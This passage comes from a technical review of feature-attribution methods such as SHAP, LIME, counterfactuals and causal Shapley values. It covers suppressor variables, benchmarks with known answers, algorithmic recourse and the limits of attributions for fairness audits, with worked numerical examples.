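where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten, $Y$ is 1 for a diabetic patient and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise. A reading of 125 is typical of a healthy patient who ate 100 units of carbohydrate and of a diabetic who ate none. A large breakfast is therefore a reason to discount a high reading, and the Shapley values for $C$ are negative when $C$ is high. Someone who took them as a finding about diabetes would conclude that a large breakfast makes the disease less likely.

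### A worked example

The smallest example in Haufe and colleagues' paper has two features, with $X_1 = Y - X_2$. Let $Y$ and $X_2$ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Then $X_2$ alone gives no information about $Y$. $X_1$ has a correlation of 0.71 with $Y$, and the best prediction from $X_1$ alone, $X_1/2$, has an average squared error of 0.5. A model that outputs $X_1 + X_2$ predicts $Y$ exactly.

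A case with $X_1 = -1$ and $X_2 = 2$ has an output of 1. Its SHAP values depend on whether the analyst fills in an absent feature from the whole population (the marginal expectation) or only from cases with the same value of the other feature (the conditional expectation). In the whole population, both features average 0. Among cases with $X_1 = -1$, $X_2$ averages 0.5 and $Y$ averages −0.5. Among cases with $X_2 = 2$, $X_1$ averages −2.

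| Features fixed | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1 = -1$ | −1 + 0 = −1 | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 |
| $X_2 = 2$ | 0 + 2 = 2 | −2 + 2 = 0 |
| Both | −1 + 2 = 1 | −1 + 2 = 1 |

Averaging over the two orders gives, with the marginal expectation,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12[(-1-0)+(1-2)] = -1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12[(2-0)+(1-(-1))] = 2$$

and with the conditional expectation,

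$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12[(-0.5-0)+(1-0)] = 0.25, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12[(0-0)+(1-(-0.5))] = 0.75$$

Either way, the feature with no association with the outcome gets the larger value. The conditional expectation accounts for the correlation between the features, and fixing $X_2$ first correctly leaves the expected output unchanged. But fixing $X_2$ after $X_1$ moves the expected output from −0.5 to 1, because $X_2$ shows how much of $X_1$ was noise. SHAP gives $X_2$ half of that change.

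Other explanations of this model have the same fault. The gradient is 1 for both features, and the nearest counterfactual with an output of 0 lowers both by 0.5. The model is interpretable, since anyone can read its rule, "add the two features", but the equal weights wrongly suggest that the features are equally related to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues therefore think that the interpretable models Rudin recommends also have this problem.

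### Proofs for each method

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what many methods do in a slightly more general problem. The outcome $y$ is either −1 or 1. The first feature is $y$ plus noise, and the second is noise alone. The two noises have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best possible classifier is linear, and its weights satisfy

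$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

If the noises are correlated, the best classifier must use the second feature, the suppressor. With $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, the ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative feature's is −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude. Other settings make it more than twice as large, so keeping only the top-ranked features does not solve the problem.

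| Method | Result for the suppressor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients | Non-zero | The values follow the model's weights |
| SHAP, marginal expectation | Non-zero | The value is the weight times the feature's value |
| SHAP, conditional expectation | Non-zero | The suppressor becomes informative once the other feature is fixed |
| Nearest counterfactual | Changes the suppressor | The shortest route to the decision boundary changes both features |
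| Permutation importance (the loss in accuracy when the feature's values are shuffled) | Non-zero | Shuffling stops the model from removing the noise |
| Pattern (the feature's covariance with the output) | Zero | The output does not vary with the suppressor |
| FIRM (how much the average output varies with the feature's value) | Zero | The average output is the same at every value |
| Shapley values of explained variance, using one fitted model | Zero | The calculation uses each feature's own correlation with the outcome |

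The methods in the last three rows use the correlations in the data, while most of the others use only the model. But using the data does not guarantee that a highlighted feature is statistically related to the outcome, as conditional SHAP shows.

These proofs concern one linear problem with a suppressor that is perfectly independent of the outcome, and Wilming and colleagues don't expect this to be typical of real data. An earlier simulation study, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found the same fault in anchors and in LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through a network layer by layer). It also cautions that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

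### Benchmarks with known answers

For more complicated models, researchers build datasets in which they know the relevant features. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, drew a T-shaped or L-shaped block on a noisy background of 64 by 64 pixels and trained models to classify the images. They made 40,000 images for each of several tasks. In the simplest, each shape has a fixed place. In others, the shape moves and rotates, or both shapes appear and the class depends on whether they are the same (both brighter or both darker than the background) or different (one brighter, one darker). In some versions, they also smoothed the background so that neighbouring pixels resembled each other. A pixel just outside the shape then carries information about the noise underneath the shape, which makes it a suppressor.

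The researchers scored 16 methods by how much of the attribution fell on the shapes and how far the rest lay from them. Smoothing the background lowered the scores in most cases. With smoothed backgrounds, an edge-detection filter that had no access to the model outscored nearly all the methods when the shapes moved or when both shapes appeared. The networks classified at least 99.5% of the test images correctly in these tasks, so poor models can't be the reason. No method was best in every case, and two networks with similar accuracy could receive very different explanations.

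Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) built a similar test, *GECOBench*, from text. They took 1,610 sentences about the plots of well-known books and wrote each in a female, a male and a non-binary version. They then trained variants of the language model BERT to tell the versions apart. Only the altered words are associated with the label, so an explanation's score is the share of its attribution that falls on them. They altered every gendered word in the easier dataset but only words referring to the grammatical subject in the harder one, where "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Aunt".

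Most methods scored below 0.25 on the harder dataset and often above that on the easier one. The retrained BERT models classified 90% to 99% of the harder test sentences correctly. Integrated Gradients did best and consistently beat random numbers. But a low score partly reflects how few words count as correct. Only two of the seven words in the example differ between versions, so random numbers would average 0.29 there. A correct model may also need words that don't count as correct. "Aunt" occurs in all three versions and is not associated with the label, but the model has to rule out the aunt as the subject.

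Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attributions respond to statistical relevance. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the class. The third had no watermark. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their score for separating the classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when they were tested on the second version.

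Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to test photographs with and without the watermark. The watermarked area received about twice the average attribution when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent, whichever version the network had learned from. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

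This doesn't prove that the attributions are independent of the model. A network trained on uninformative watermarks may have learned to subtract them, as one does with a suppressor, and an unfamiliar watermark could affect a network that had never seen one. Another of their results is harder to explain this way. They reversed the colour coding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and trained new networks, which were about as accurate as before. Gradient SHAP (an approximation of SHAP for neural networks) and one form of LRP now gave the watermark area less attribution with the watermark than without it. This is probably because the baseline of zero means black in one coding and white in the other.

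### Attempts to remove the fault

If correlated features cause the problem, removing the correlations should help. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested five transformations that do this on small XAI-TRIS images with smoothed backgrounds. The best three brought the average scores of 16 explanation methods close to those for unsmoothed backgrounds, though the gains varied considerably between methods. This supports the view that correlations are the cause, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model, because the researchers trained a new model on each transformed dataset.

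PatternLocal, from Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, can be applied to an existing model. It starts with the weights $w$ of a local linear explanation such as LIME. It then measures, among training examples close to the input, how each feature varies with the output of that linear explanation:

$$a = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x,\; w^\top x)}{\operatorname{Var}(w^\top x)}$$

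In the worked example, $w = (1, 1)$ and $w^\top x = Y$. If the neighbourhood is wide enough to have the same covariances as the whole population, the result is 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$. Gjølbye and colleagues also tested the methods on a non-linear problem with a suppressor. LIME, Kernel SHAP and the gradient gave the suppressor substantial values, while PatternLocal gave it values near zero. PatternLocal also consistently did best on XAI-TRIS after every method had been extensively tuned. It needs representative training data, with enough examples near the input.

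A stricter approach would test whether each feature on its own is associated with the outcome. Martin and Haufe object that this misses features that matter only in combination. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and the outcome is 1 if they land on different sides. Neither coin alone is associated with the outcome, but together they determine it. The statistical association property would require an attribution of zero for both.

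The objection also applies to the benchmarks. In the XAI-TRIS task with both shapes, a pixel inside a shape is equally likely to be brightened or darkened in either class, so no single pixel is associated with the label. The benchmark still treats these pixels as relevant because of how its designers built the images.

The coins are a difficult case for the whole approach because they resemble suppressors. Each coin is informative only once the other is known, just as $X_2$ is informative only once $X_1$ is known. Martin and Haufe conclude that the analyst needs to know what causes what. Their modified Shapley values, which require a causal diagram, give the breakfast no importance.

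### True to the model or true to the data

One can reply that an attribution is supposed to describe the model, and that the model does use $X_2$. In *GECOBench*, Wilming and colleagues acknowledge this tension between "model-centric" and "data-centric" explanations, and say that being correct according to the data is not necessarily the main purpose of every explanation. Gjølbye and colleagues also accept part of the reply. They fit PatternLocal to the model's output because fitting it to the true labels would explain the task instead of the model.

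By this standard, the marginal SHAP values of −1 and 2 are exactly right, since they are what each feature contributes to the sum. The conditional values are harder to defend. They gave $X_2$ a share of the credit without any association between $X_2$ and the outcome, and they can also credit a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the model simply outputs $X_1$. For the same case, the expected output is −1 with $X_1$ fixed, −2 with $X_2$ fixed and −1 with both fixed. The conditional SHAP values are then

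$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12[(-1-0)+(-1-(-2))] = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12[(-2-0)+(-1-(-1))] = -1$$

All of the credit goes to the feature that the model doesn't contain.

Suppose an attribution only has to be true to the model. The next table lists what a user might conclude from the marginal SHAP value of 2 for $X_2$ in the original example.

| Conclusion | Is it correct? |
|---|---|
| The model needs $X_2$ as an input | Yes |
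| Entering a different $X_2$ with the same $X_1$ would change the output | Yes |
| Cases with a high $X_2$ tend to get higher outputs | No, the output equals $Y$, which is independent of $X_2$ |
| $X_2$ is associated with the outcome | No |
| The model would be better without $X_2$ | No, the average squared error would rise from 0 to at least 0.5 |

Post-hoc explanations can support conclusions about the model's formula. These are useful to a developer who wants to know which inputs the model needs, although Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits even these conclusions for non-linear models. The explanations don't support the conclusions a doctor or scientist would want to draw about how a highlighted feature relates to the outcome. The doctor in Ribeiro and colleagues' flu example could wrongly reject a good model because the explanation highlights something unrelated to the disease. If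 she knows that blood pressure rises with age, she may recognise that the model uses age as a correction, but the explanation doesn't show this.

No single number for $X_2$ can meet both standards, because it must be non-zero to show that the model uses the feature and zero to show that the feature is unrelated to the outcome. PatternLocal's zero is correct about the data, but it hides that changing $X_2$ would change the model's output. An analyst who needs to know both can report the attribution next to the feature's own association with the outcome. In this example that association is zero, which would reveal the problem, but it would also be zero for the coins.

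### Conclusions about data in business research

If attributions describe only the model, many of their published uses are unjustified. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 700 business papers from 2018 to 2024 that cited SHAP or LIME. They found 150 that used either method to explain a model, 109 of them in leading journals. Of the 150, 42% drew conclusions about the data from the explanations. Typical claims were that a feature has a positive or negative effect on the outcome, that it matters more than another feature, or that it is among the most important. One paper used SHAP to say what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and advised managers to plan their services accordingly.

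To test such claims, Ragodos and colleagues simulated data in which the outcome was a linear function of the features, so they knew each feature's true effect (its coefficient, which need not be causal). They trained black-box models on the data and compared the SHAP and LIME explanations with the true effects on the sign of each effect, the ranking of the features and the choice of the most important ones. The explanations typically failed to match the true effects, even in sign, and the match got worse as the number of features grew. Mismatches occurred even when the features were independent and the model predicted well.

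In the lender example from the earlier sections, the refused applicant's SHAP value for income is −10, so a researcher who read the sign as the direction of the effect would wrongly conclude that income lowers the score. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean. For the applicant, this gives −10/(30 − 40) = 1 for income and −6/(10 − 8) = −3 for debt, which are the model's true weights. In their tests, the correction improved the match but did not make it reliable. Averaging the explanations of several accurate models also showed promise, but combining SHAP with LIME did not help.

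The sign test is a strict test of SHAP, because even with independent features and a perfect linear model, the sign is wrong for everyone whose feature value is below average. Researchers who plot SHAP values against a feature such as income would see the SHAP values rise with income, and would get the direction right. This defence doesn't apply to SHAP's feature rankings or to cases with suppressor variables.

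Ragodos and colleagues use a different standard from Haufe and colleagues. In the worked example, the outcome is exactly $X_1 + X_2$, so the coefficient of $X_2$ is 1. A regression analyst would call that the effect of $X_2$ with $X_1$ held fixed, but under the statistical association property, $X_2$ must receive an attribution of zero. Researchers who say that an explanation reveals "the importance of a feature in the data" therefore have to say which they mean. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

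### Selecting relevant features

The results are more favourable when the aim is to pick out a set of relevant features from a whole dataset. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions* (Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka, 2024) tested two global methods based on the Shapley formula. Shapley effects divide the variation in a model's output among the features, while SAGE values (Shapley additive global importance) divide the model's predictive performance among them.

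They used four synthetic datasets whose relevant features they knew, and two kinds of model: logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees. They drew 100 random samples from each dataset and had each method pick as many features as were truly relevant. They then recorded how often each method found the correct set and how stable its choices were across samples, counting a stability score above 0.75 as excellent. They expected the results to depend on the amount of data, measured as the number of cases in the smaller class divided by the number of features.

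| Model | Cases in the smaller class per feature | Correct set found | Stability: Shapley effects | Stability: SAGE | Stability: average absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5 | Not consistently | 0.81 | 0.74 | – |
| Logistic regression | 18 | More often, though less often than by optimal selection | 0.85 | 0.82 | – |
| XGBoost | 100 | Almost never | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
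| XGBoost | 200 | Mostly, but rarely with SHAP | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

With enough data, both global methods usually found the relevant features, and for XGBoost they did so far more often than averages of ordinary SHAP values. How well the model predicts is a poor guide to whether there is enough data. XGBoost separated the classes perfectly in both of its datasets, yet with 100 cases per feature the methods almost never found the correct set of features. Wallsberger and colleagues also gave the methods the number of features to pick, which an analyst wouldn't normally know.

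Suppressors arise from correlation between features, which the experiments did not vary. In the worked example, the result depends on how the analyst fills in absent features. With the conditional expectation, $X_1$ alone accounts for half of the variance of $Y$, $X_2$ alone for none, and the two together for all of it. Shapley effects and SAGE values then both give 0.75 to $X_1$ and 0.25 to $X_2$, so a suppressor could still be listed as relevant. With the marginal expectation, both methods give 1 to $X_1$ and 0 to $X_2$.

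## Whether a highlighted feature has a causal effect

A feature can be associated with an outcome without affecting it. Anyone who wants to act on an explanation, such as a doctor choosing a treatment or an applicant trying to get a loan, needs to know what would happen if the feature changed.

### Effects on the output and effects on the outcome

Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, imagines a patient, Jack, whom a model diagnoses with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. His doctor could run the model on altered copies of his record and find that a lower heart rate would change the diagnosis. This would show that heart rate has a causal effect on the model's output, but not that slowing Jack's heart would cure him, because a fast heart rate may only be a sign of a hidden process that causes the disease.

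An analyst can easily measure a feature's effect on the model's output by changing the feature in any input and seeing what happens, if the model stays fixed, always gives the same answer to the same input and takes little compute to run. The feature's effect on the real-world outcome is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, and a hidden common cause can make two things vary together when neither affects the other.

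An explanation can correctly identify the features that affect a model's output without showing whether they cause the outcome the model predicts. Suppose a fast heart rate causes a disease in one city, while in another an unrecorded process causes both. The two cities' hospitals could still have identical records and so train the same model. SHAP, LIME or a counterfactual search would then give the same explanation in both cities, since these methods use only the model and the data. But a drug that slows the heart would prevent the disease only in the first city.

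A feature can also affect the outcome without affecting the model's prediction. If smoking causes a disease by damaging the lungs, and the records include a precise measurement of that damage, an accurate model may not use smoking status. Changing a smoker's record to "non-smoker" would then leave the prediction unchanged, even though giving up smoking could prevent the disease.

### Conditional and marginal SHAP as a causal choice

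When features are correlated, SHAP values depend on whether the analyst averages over the whole population (the marginal expectation) or only over matching cases (the conditional expectation). Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation and used the marginal one as an approximation because it was easier to compute. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the marginal expectation is the right quantity to use.

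They separate a person's true features from the numbers that the computer receives. The two normally agree, but an analyst can type in a different income without changing anyone's salary. Typing in new values for the features in a set $S$ leaves the other inputs as they were, so the average output becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

Here $do$ means that the analyst sets the values instead of observing them, and $\bar S$ stands for the remaining features. The right-hand side is the marginal expectation. The conditional expectation averages over people who happen to have the values $x_S$, who usually differ from the rest of the population in other features too. The argument relies only on the fact that the inputs determine the output, so the analyst doesn't need to know how the features affect one another in the world.

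Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so the average of $x_1$ among cases with $x_2 = 1$ is 0.8. The case to explain has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$.

| Features fixed | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 0.8 | 0 |
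| Both | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders gives, with the conditional expectation,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12[(1-0)+(1-0.8)] = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12[(0.8-0)+(1-1)] = 0.4$$

and with the marginal expectation,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12[(1-0)+(1-0)] = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12[(0-0)+(1-1)] = 0$$

As in the previous section, the conditional version gives credit to a feature the model never uses, here 40% of the total. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the two features are always equal, and the unused feature gets half.

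*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) shows where the 0.4 comes from. Suppose the analyst knows which feature causes the other and always fixes the cause first. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, then $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, then $x_2$ gets 0.8 and $x_1$ gets the remaining 0.2. Averaging the two cases gives the conditional values of 0.6 and 0.4. Conditional SHAP therefore amounts to assuming each causal direction in turn and averaging the results, even if a third factor causes both features.

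The 0.4 has a correct non-causal interpretation. Someone who learns only that $x_2 = 1$ should raise her estimate of the output from 0 to 0.8. Knowing $x_2$ therefore helps her predict the output, but it would be a mistake to read this as the effect of $x_2$.

Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on simulated data and on smartphone recordings of people's movements, and the marginal version came much closer to the "true" attributions. These experiments add little to the argument, because the models were linear and the true attribution was defined as each weight times the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly what marginal SHAP computes for a linear model.

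### Unrealistic inputs

The marginal version has the drawback of combining feature values that don't occur together. Rozenfeld points out that if the features are age and possession of a driving licence, it may run the model on a licence holder under 16. Watson cites a similar example from Hooker and Mentch, in which shuffling the values of "pregnant" makes a model predict outcomes for pregnant men. The training data contain no such cases, so the model's accuracy on real people doesn't show how it will behave in these cases.

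Janzing and colleagues' example with two features that are always equal shows how much this can matter. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One model outputs $x_1$ and another outputs $x_2$, so they agree on every real case. For a case with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, marginal SHAP gives 0.5 to the feature the model uses and 0 to the other. The two models get different explanations only because marginal SHAP also evaluates them on inputs such as $x_1 = 1, x_2 = 0$, which never occur. Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each feature for both models.

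A developer may want to know that the two models differ, because one of them could fail if the features stopped being correlated. A person affected by the decision has less use for this information, because both models would give her the same result. Rozenfeld regards unrealistic inputs as a practical problem that analysts can partly remedy, and the conditional version's false causal links as an error of principle. This is a good reason to prefer the marginal version for questions about the model's formula. But a complex model's marginal SHAP values can depend heavily on its outputs for unrealistic inputs, which nobody has been able to check.

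### Recourse

Recourse is advice on how to get a better decision from a model. The model scores the applicant again after she acts on the advice, so the advice has to account for everything her action changes.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that counterfactual explanations are a poor source of advice on how to get a different decision. In their example, a bank grants a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. One counterfactual is a raise of $25,000 with the same balance. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to the balance.

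Acting on a counterfactual can also fail to bring any benefit. Karimi and colleagues describe a team that moves a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better harvest at higher altitude. The temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of ascent, which may cancel the benefit.

The invented lender can supply the numbers. Its score is 50 + income − 3 × debt, in thousands of pounds, and one counterfactual for the refused applicant, who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, was an income of £45,000. Suppose now that people borrow more as they earn more:

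$$\text{debt} = 0.4 \times \text{income} + u$$

where $u$ covers everything else that affects a person's debt. The consequences of a pay rise follow in three steps, which Karimi and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality.

1. Find $u$ from the applicant's present situation. Since 10 = 0.4 × 30 + $u$, her $u$ is −2.
2. Set her income to 45.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on income. Her debt becomes 0.4 × 45 − 2 = 16, and her score becomes 50 + 45 − 48 = 47.

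The lender refuses her again, with a lower score than before. The counterfactual is still true of the model, which would approve an income of £45,000 with a debt of £10,000, but a pay rise also increases her debt. No pay rise would help, because each extra £1,000 of income adds 1 point directly and subtracts 1.2 points through the added debt. Paying her debt down to £5,000 would get her approved, since in this example her debt doesn't affect her income.

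Karimi and colleagues prove that a person who changes only the features that a counterfactual changes will, in general, reach that counterfactual only if those features don't affect any others. The applicant could refuse to borrow more as her income rises, but that is an additional action, and the counterfactual doesn't account for the effort it takes.

They propose searching for the cheapest set of actions instead, with the downstream effects included:

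$$A^* \in \arg\min_A \; \text{cost}(A; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad h(x_A) \neq h(x)$$

Here $h$ is the model's decision, $x$ is the person's current situation and $x_A$ is her situation after the actions $A$ take effect. The analyst can rule out impossible actions, such as getting younger. Some features, such as a credit score, can change only when other features change. The analyst must also decide whether an action replaces an existing cause or adds to it. For example, someone who borrows from relatives to raise her bank balance can still save from her salary.

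Karimi and colleagues tried this on German credit data. The counterfactual for a 32-year-old man whom the model rated a risky customer was to be six years older. Their method recommended waiting one year and asking to borrow $800 less, which took 42% less effort by their measure. Across 50 rejected people, the actions taken from counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than those their method recommended with one kind of model, and 65% more with another. Their method was almost certain to do better, because it searches for the action that takes the least effort under the same assumed causal model that determines what each action achieves. Nobody tried the actions in real life.

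The method also requires the true causal model, which Karimi and colleagues admit is rarely known. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) takes a probabilistic approach to this problem. But counterfactual advice also makes a causal assumption, either that the features don't affect one another or that people can hold the rest fixed without extra effort.

Even successful recourse can change the decision without changing the outcome the model predicts. An applicant who borrows from relatives to raise her bank balance may get a loan, but she is no more likely to repay it.

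### Explanation methods that use a causal graph

Several methods build knowledge of the world into the attribution by using a causal graph that the analyst supplies, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes and colleagues calculate the expected output when the analyst sets some features and lets the effects spread to the others. The graph affects the attributions even for the model that outputs $x_1$. The table gives the values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the example with a correlation of 0.8.

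| What causes the correlation | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP | Causal Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ affects $x_2$ | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 0 |
| $x_2$ affects $x_1$ | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| A third factor affects both | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 0 |

Only the causal values depend on how the features affect each other in the world. If $x_2$ affects $x_1$, changing $x_2$ changes the output, even though the model does not use $x_2$. The data are the same in all three rows, so the analyst has to learn the causal graph from another source.

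A feature's measured importance can depend heavily on the method used. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) simulated a feature, G, that was correlated with another feature, D. G accounted for 0.11 of the variation in the outcome with marginal Shapley values, 0.25 with conditional ones and 0.48 with asymmetric ones, which credit causes before their effects. The total for all features was 0.88 each time, and most of G's gain came from D's share.

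Methods with "causal" in their description don't all measure the same effect. Martin and Haufe's breakfast example, in which a patient eats before a blood glucose test for diabetes, shows the differences. A method called do-Shapley measures effects on the outcome, so it gives every feature zero, because neither the breakfast nor the glucose reading causes diabetes. Causal Shapley values describe the model's output and still give a large breakfast a negative number. Martin and Haufe's own method, cc-Shapley, credits only the glucose reading:

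$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

The method sets the other features $S$ but only observes $X_j$, the feature it is scoring. A symptom can therefore get credit for revealing a disease that it doesn't cause. The score is useful for diagnosis, but it doesn't show a doctor what to treat.

All these methods make the demanding assumptions that the graph is right and that it includes every common cause of the variables in it. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) shows how to estimate do-Shapley values from data in some cases with a hidden common cause, but the analyst still has to know the graph, including which features the hidden cause affects.

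Some methods learn the graph from data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the graph, then weights each feature by its estimated total effect, so a feature with no path to the target gets zero. Martin and Haufe recovered the graphs of 3,000 simulated linear systems with an algorithm that relies on non-normal noise. But in general, several graphs fit the same data equally well. Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, adds that the number of cases needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

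### Tests with known effects

Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, compared attributions with known causal effects. Their method modifies Integrated Gradients to also credit a feature for its effects through other features. They simulated systems of 100 to 1,000 features, trained a linear model on each and calculated how much setting a feature would change the model's output, including downstream effects. For features with no causes in the causal graph, their method ranked the effects almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values came close, while conditional SHAP and ordinary Integrated Gradients did considerably worse. In this test, the causal methods were given the system's true equations as well as the graph.

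They then tested the method with a damaged graph. The task was to find the genes that drive a cell's development in simulated cells. A random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The method scored 97.8 with the true graph. The table shows its scores after they altered part of the network that links the driving genes.

| Error in the graph | 25% of arrows | 50% of arrows | 75% of arrows |
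|---|---|---|---|
| Extra false arrows | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| Missing arrows | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed arrows | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

An analyst who is unsure whether one feature affects another should apparently include the arrow between them in the causal graph. Getting the direction wrong does far more damage, and analysts often can't determine the direction from the data.

Leaving a cause out of the graph can also produce large errors. When Michiels and colleagues removed one of the two causes of a feature, the typical error in the estimated indirect effects rose from about 29% to between 74% and 79%. If there is a hidden common cause, the method attributes its influence to the feature's direct effect, and fitting the equations better cannot correct this.

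Nobody knows the true graph for real cells, so Michiels and colleagues took one from a database of known gene interactions. They tested their method on blood cells that had or hadn't received interferon-β, a protein involved in immune responses. It ranked the regulators that respond to interferon higher than ordinary Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP did, but the list of those regulators came from another network, which was inferred by computer. The ordinary methods did better at finding genes whose activity had measurably changed. Michiels and colleagues suggest this is because the activity of regulators themselves rarely changes much. They recommend using the results to choose genes for experiments, and say the method is not meant for debugging a model.

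### Whether every explanation needs a causal model of the world

Karimi argues that explanation methods disagree because researchers neglect the true causal model of the system, which he considers the right answer. He proves that this model is sufficient and necessary for complete answers to six kinds of question about data, models and decisions. The proof of necessity is less informative than it sounds, because he defines a correct answer as whatever the true causal model implies and assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. Karimi presents the result as an ideal that researchers approximate but rarely reach, like the best possible classifier in statistics.

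Janzing and colleagues need far less than a causal model of the world to answer questions about the machine learning model alone, because its inputs determine its output and anyone with access can run it. Karimi also accepts that explanations based on correlations may be enough to detect patterns, biases or anomalies. But someone who wants to act on the result needs a causal model of the world.

### Watson's objections

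One of Watson's three objections to the field is that researchers ask for faithful explanations without saying what the explanations should be faithful to. He thinks the dispute over SHAP results from this confusion. In his view, the marginal version of SHAP suits an auditor who wants to know how the model works, and the conditional version suits a scientist who wants to learn about the system behind the data.

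Rozenfeld's analysis supports only half of this division. The conditional values in the example were 0.6 and 0.4 whichever feature was the cause, so a scientist can't learn the causal structure from them either. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations* reaches the same conclusion from a simulation in which both versions misrepresented how the data arose. Watson does say that the scientist also needs a causal model of the system, and with one she could use a method designed for causal models.

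He also objects that popular methods give no error rates. He argues that a claim deserves belief if it has passed a test that would probably have exposed it as false. LIME's output usually comes without such a test, even though a feature's weight can be positive, negative or zero depending on the width of the neighbourhood. Watson does credit anchors, which come with a stated precision. Researchers have since worked on error estimates for SHAP too, for instance in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026). Such estimates can show whether a value would change with another sample, but not whether it answers the user's question. With enough data, an analyst could estimate the 0.4 for the ignored feature very precisely, and it would still not be an effect of that feature on the model.

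Finally, he objects that researchers treat an explanation as a finished product, when people usually reach understanding by asking further questions. Karimi similarly recommends that users help correct the causal model behind an explanation. The refused applicant could help, for example, because she may well know that a better-paid job would mean borrowing money for a car, which the lender can't learn from its model.

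## Whether the weight on a protected attribute measures discrimination

A model's weight on a protected attribute, such as sex or race, doesn't show whether the model satisfies demographic parity, which means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. The rates can be very unequal even when the weight is zero, or equal when it is large. A lender could therefore be wrong to conclude that its model is fair because the SHAP value for sex or race is close to zero. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, found this inference in published research, including articles that treat a low weight as a guarantee of demographic parity.

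### Two counterexamples

Suppose half of a lender's applicants belong to group A and half to group B. The model approves everyone who lives in one postcode zone and refuses the rest. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the zone, the approval rates are 80% and 20%. The model doesn't use group membership, so the marginal SHAP value of group membership is zero for every applicant.

Conditional SHAP gives group membership +0.15 for every member of A and −0.15 for every member of B, because learning someone's group changes her expected chance of approval from 50% to 80% or 20%. These values could alert an auditor, but only because the method attributes part of the prediction to a feature that the model ignores. Lenders often leave group membership out of the inputs, and standard software then doesn't compute a value for it.

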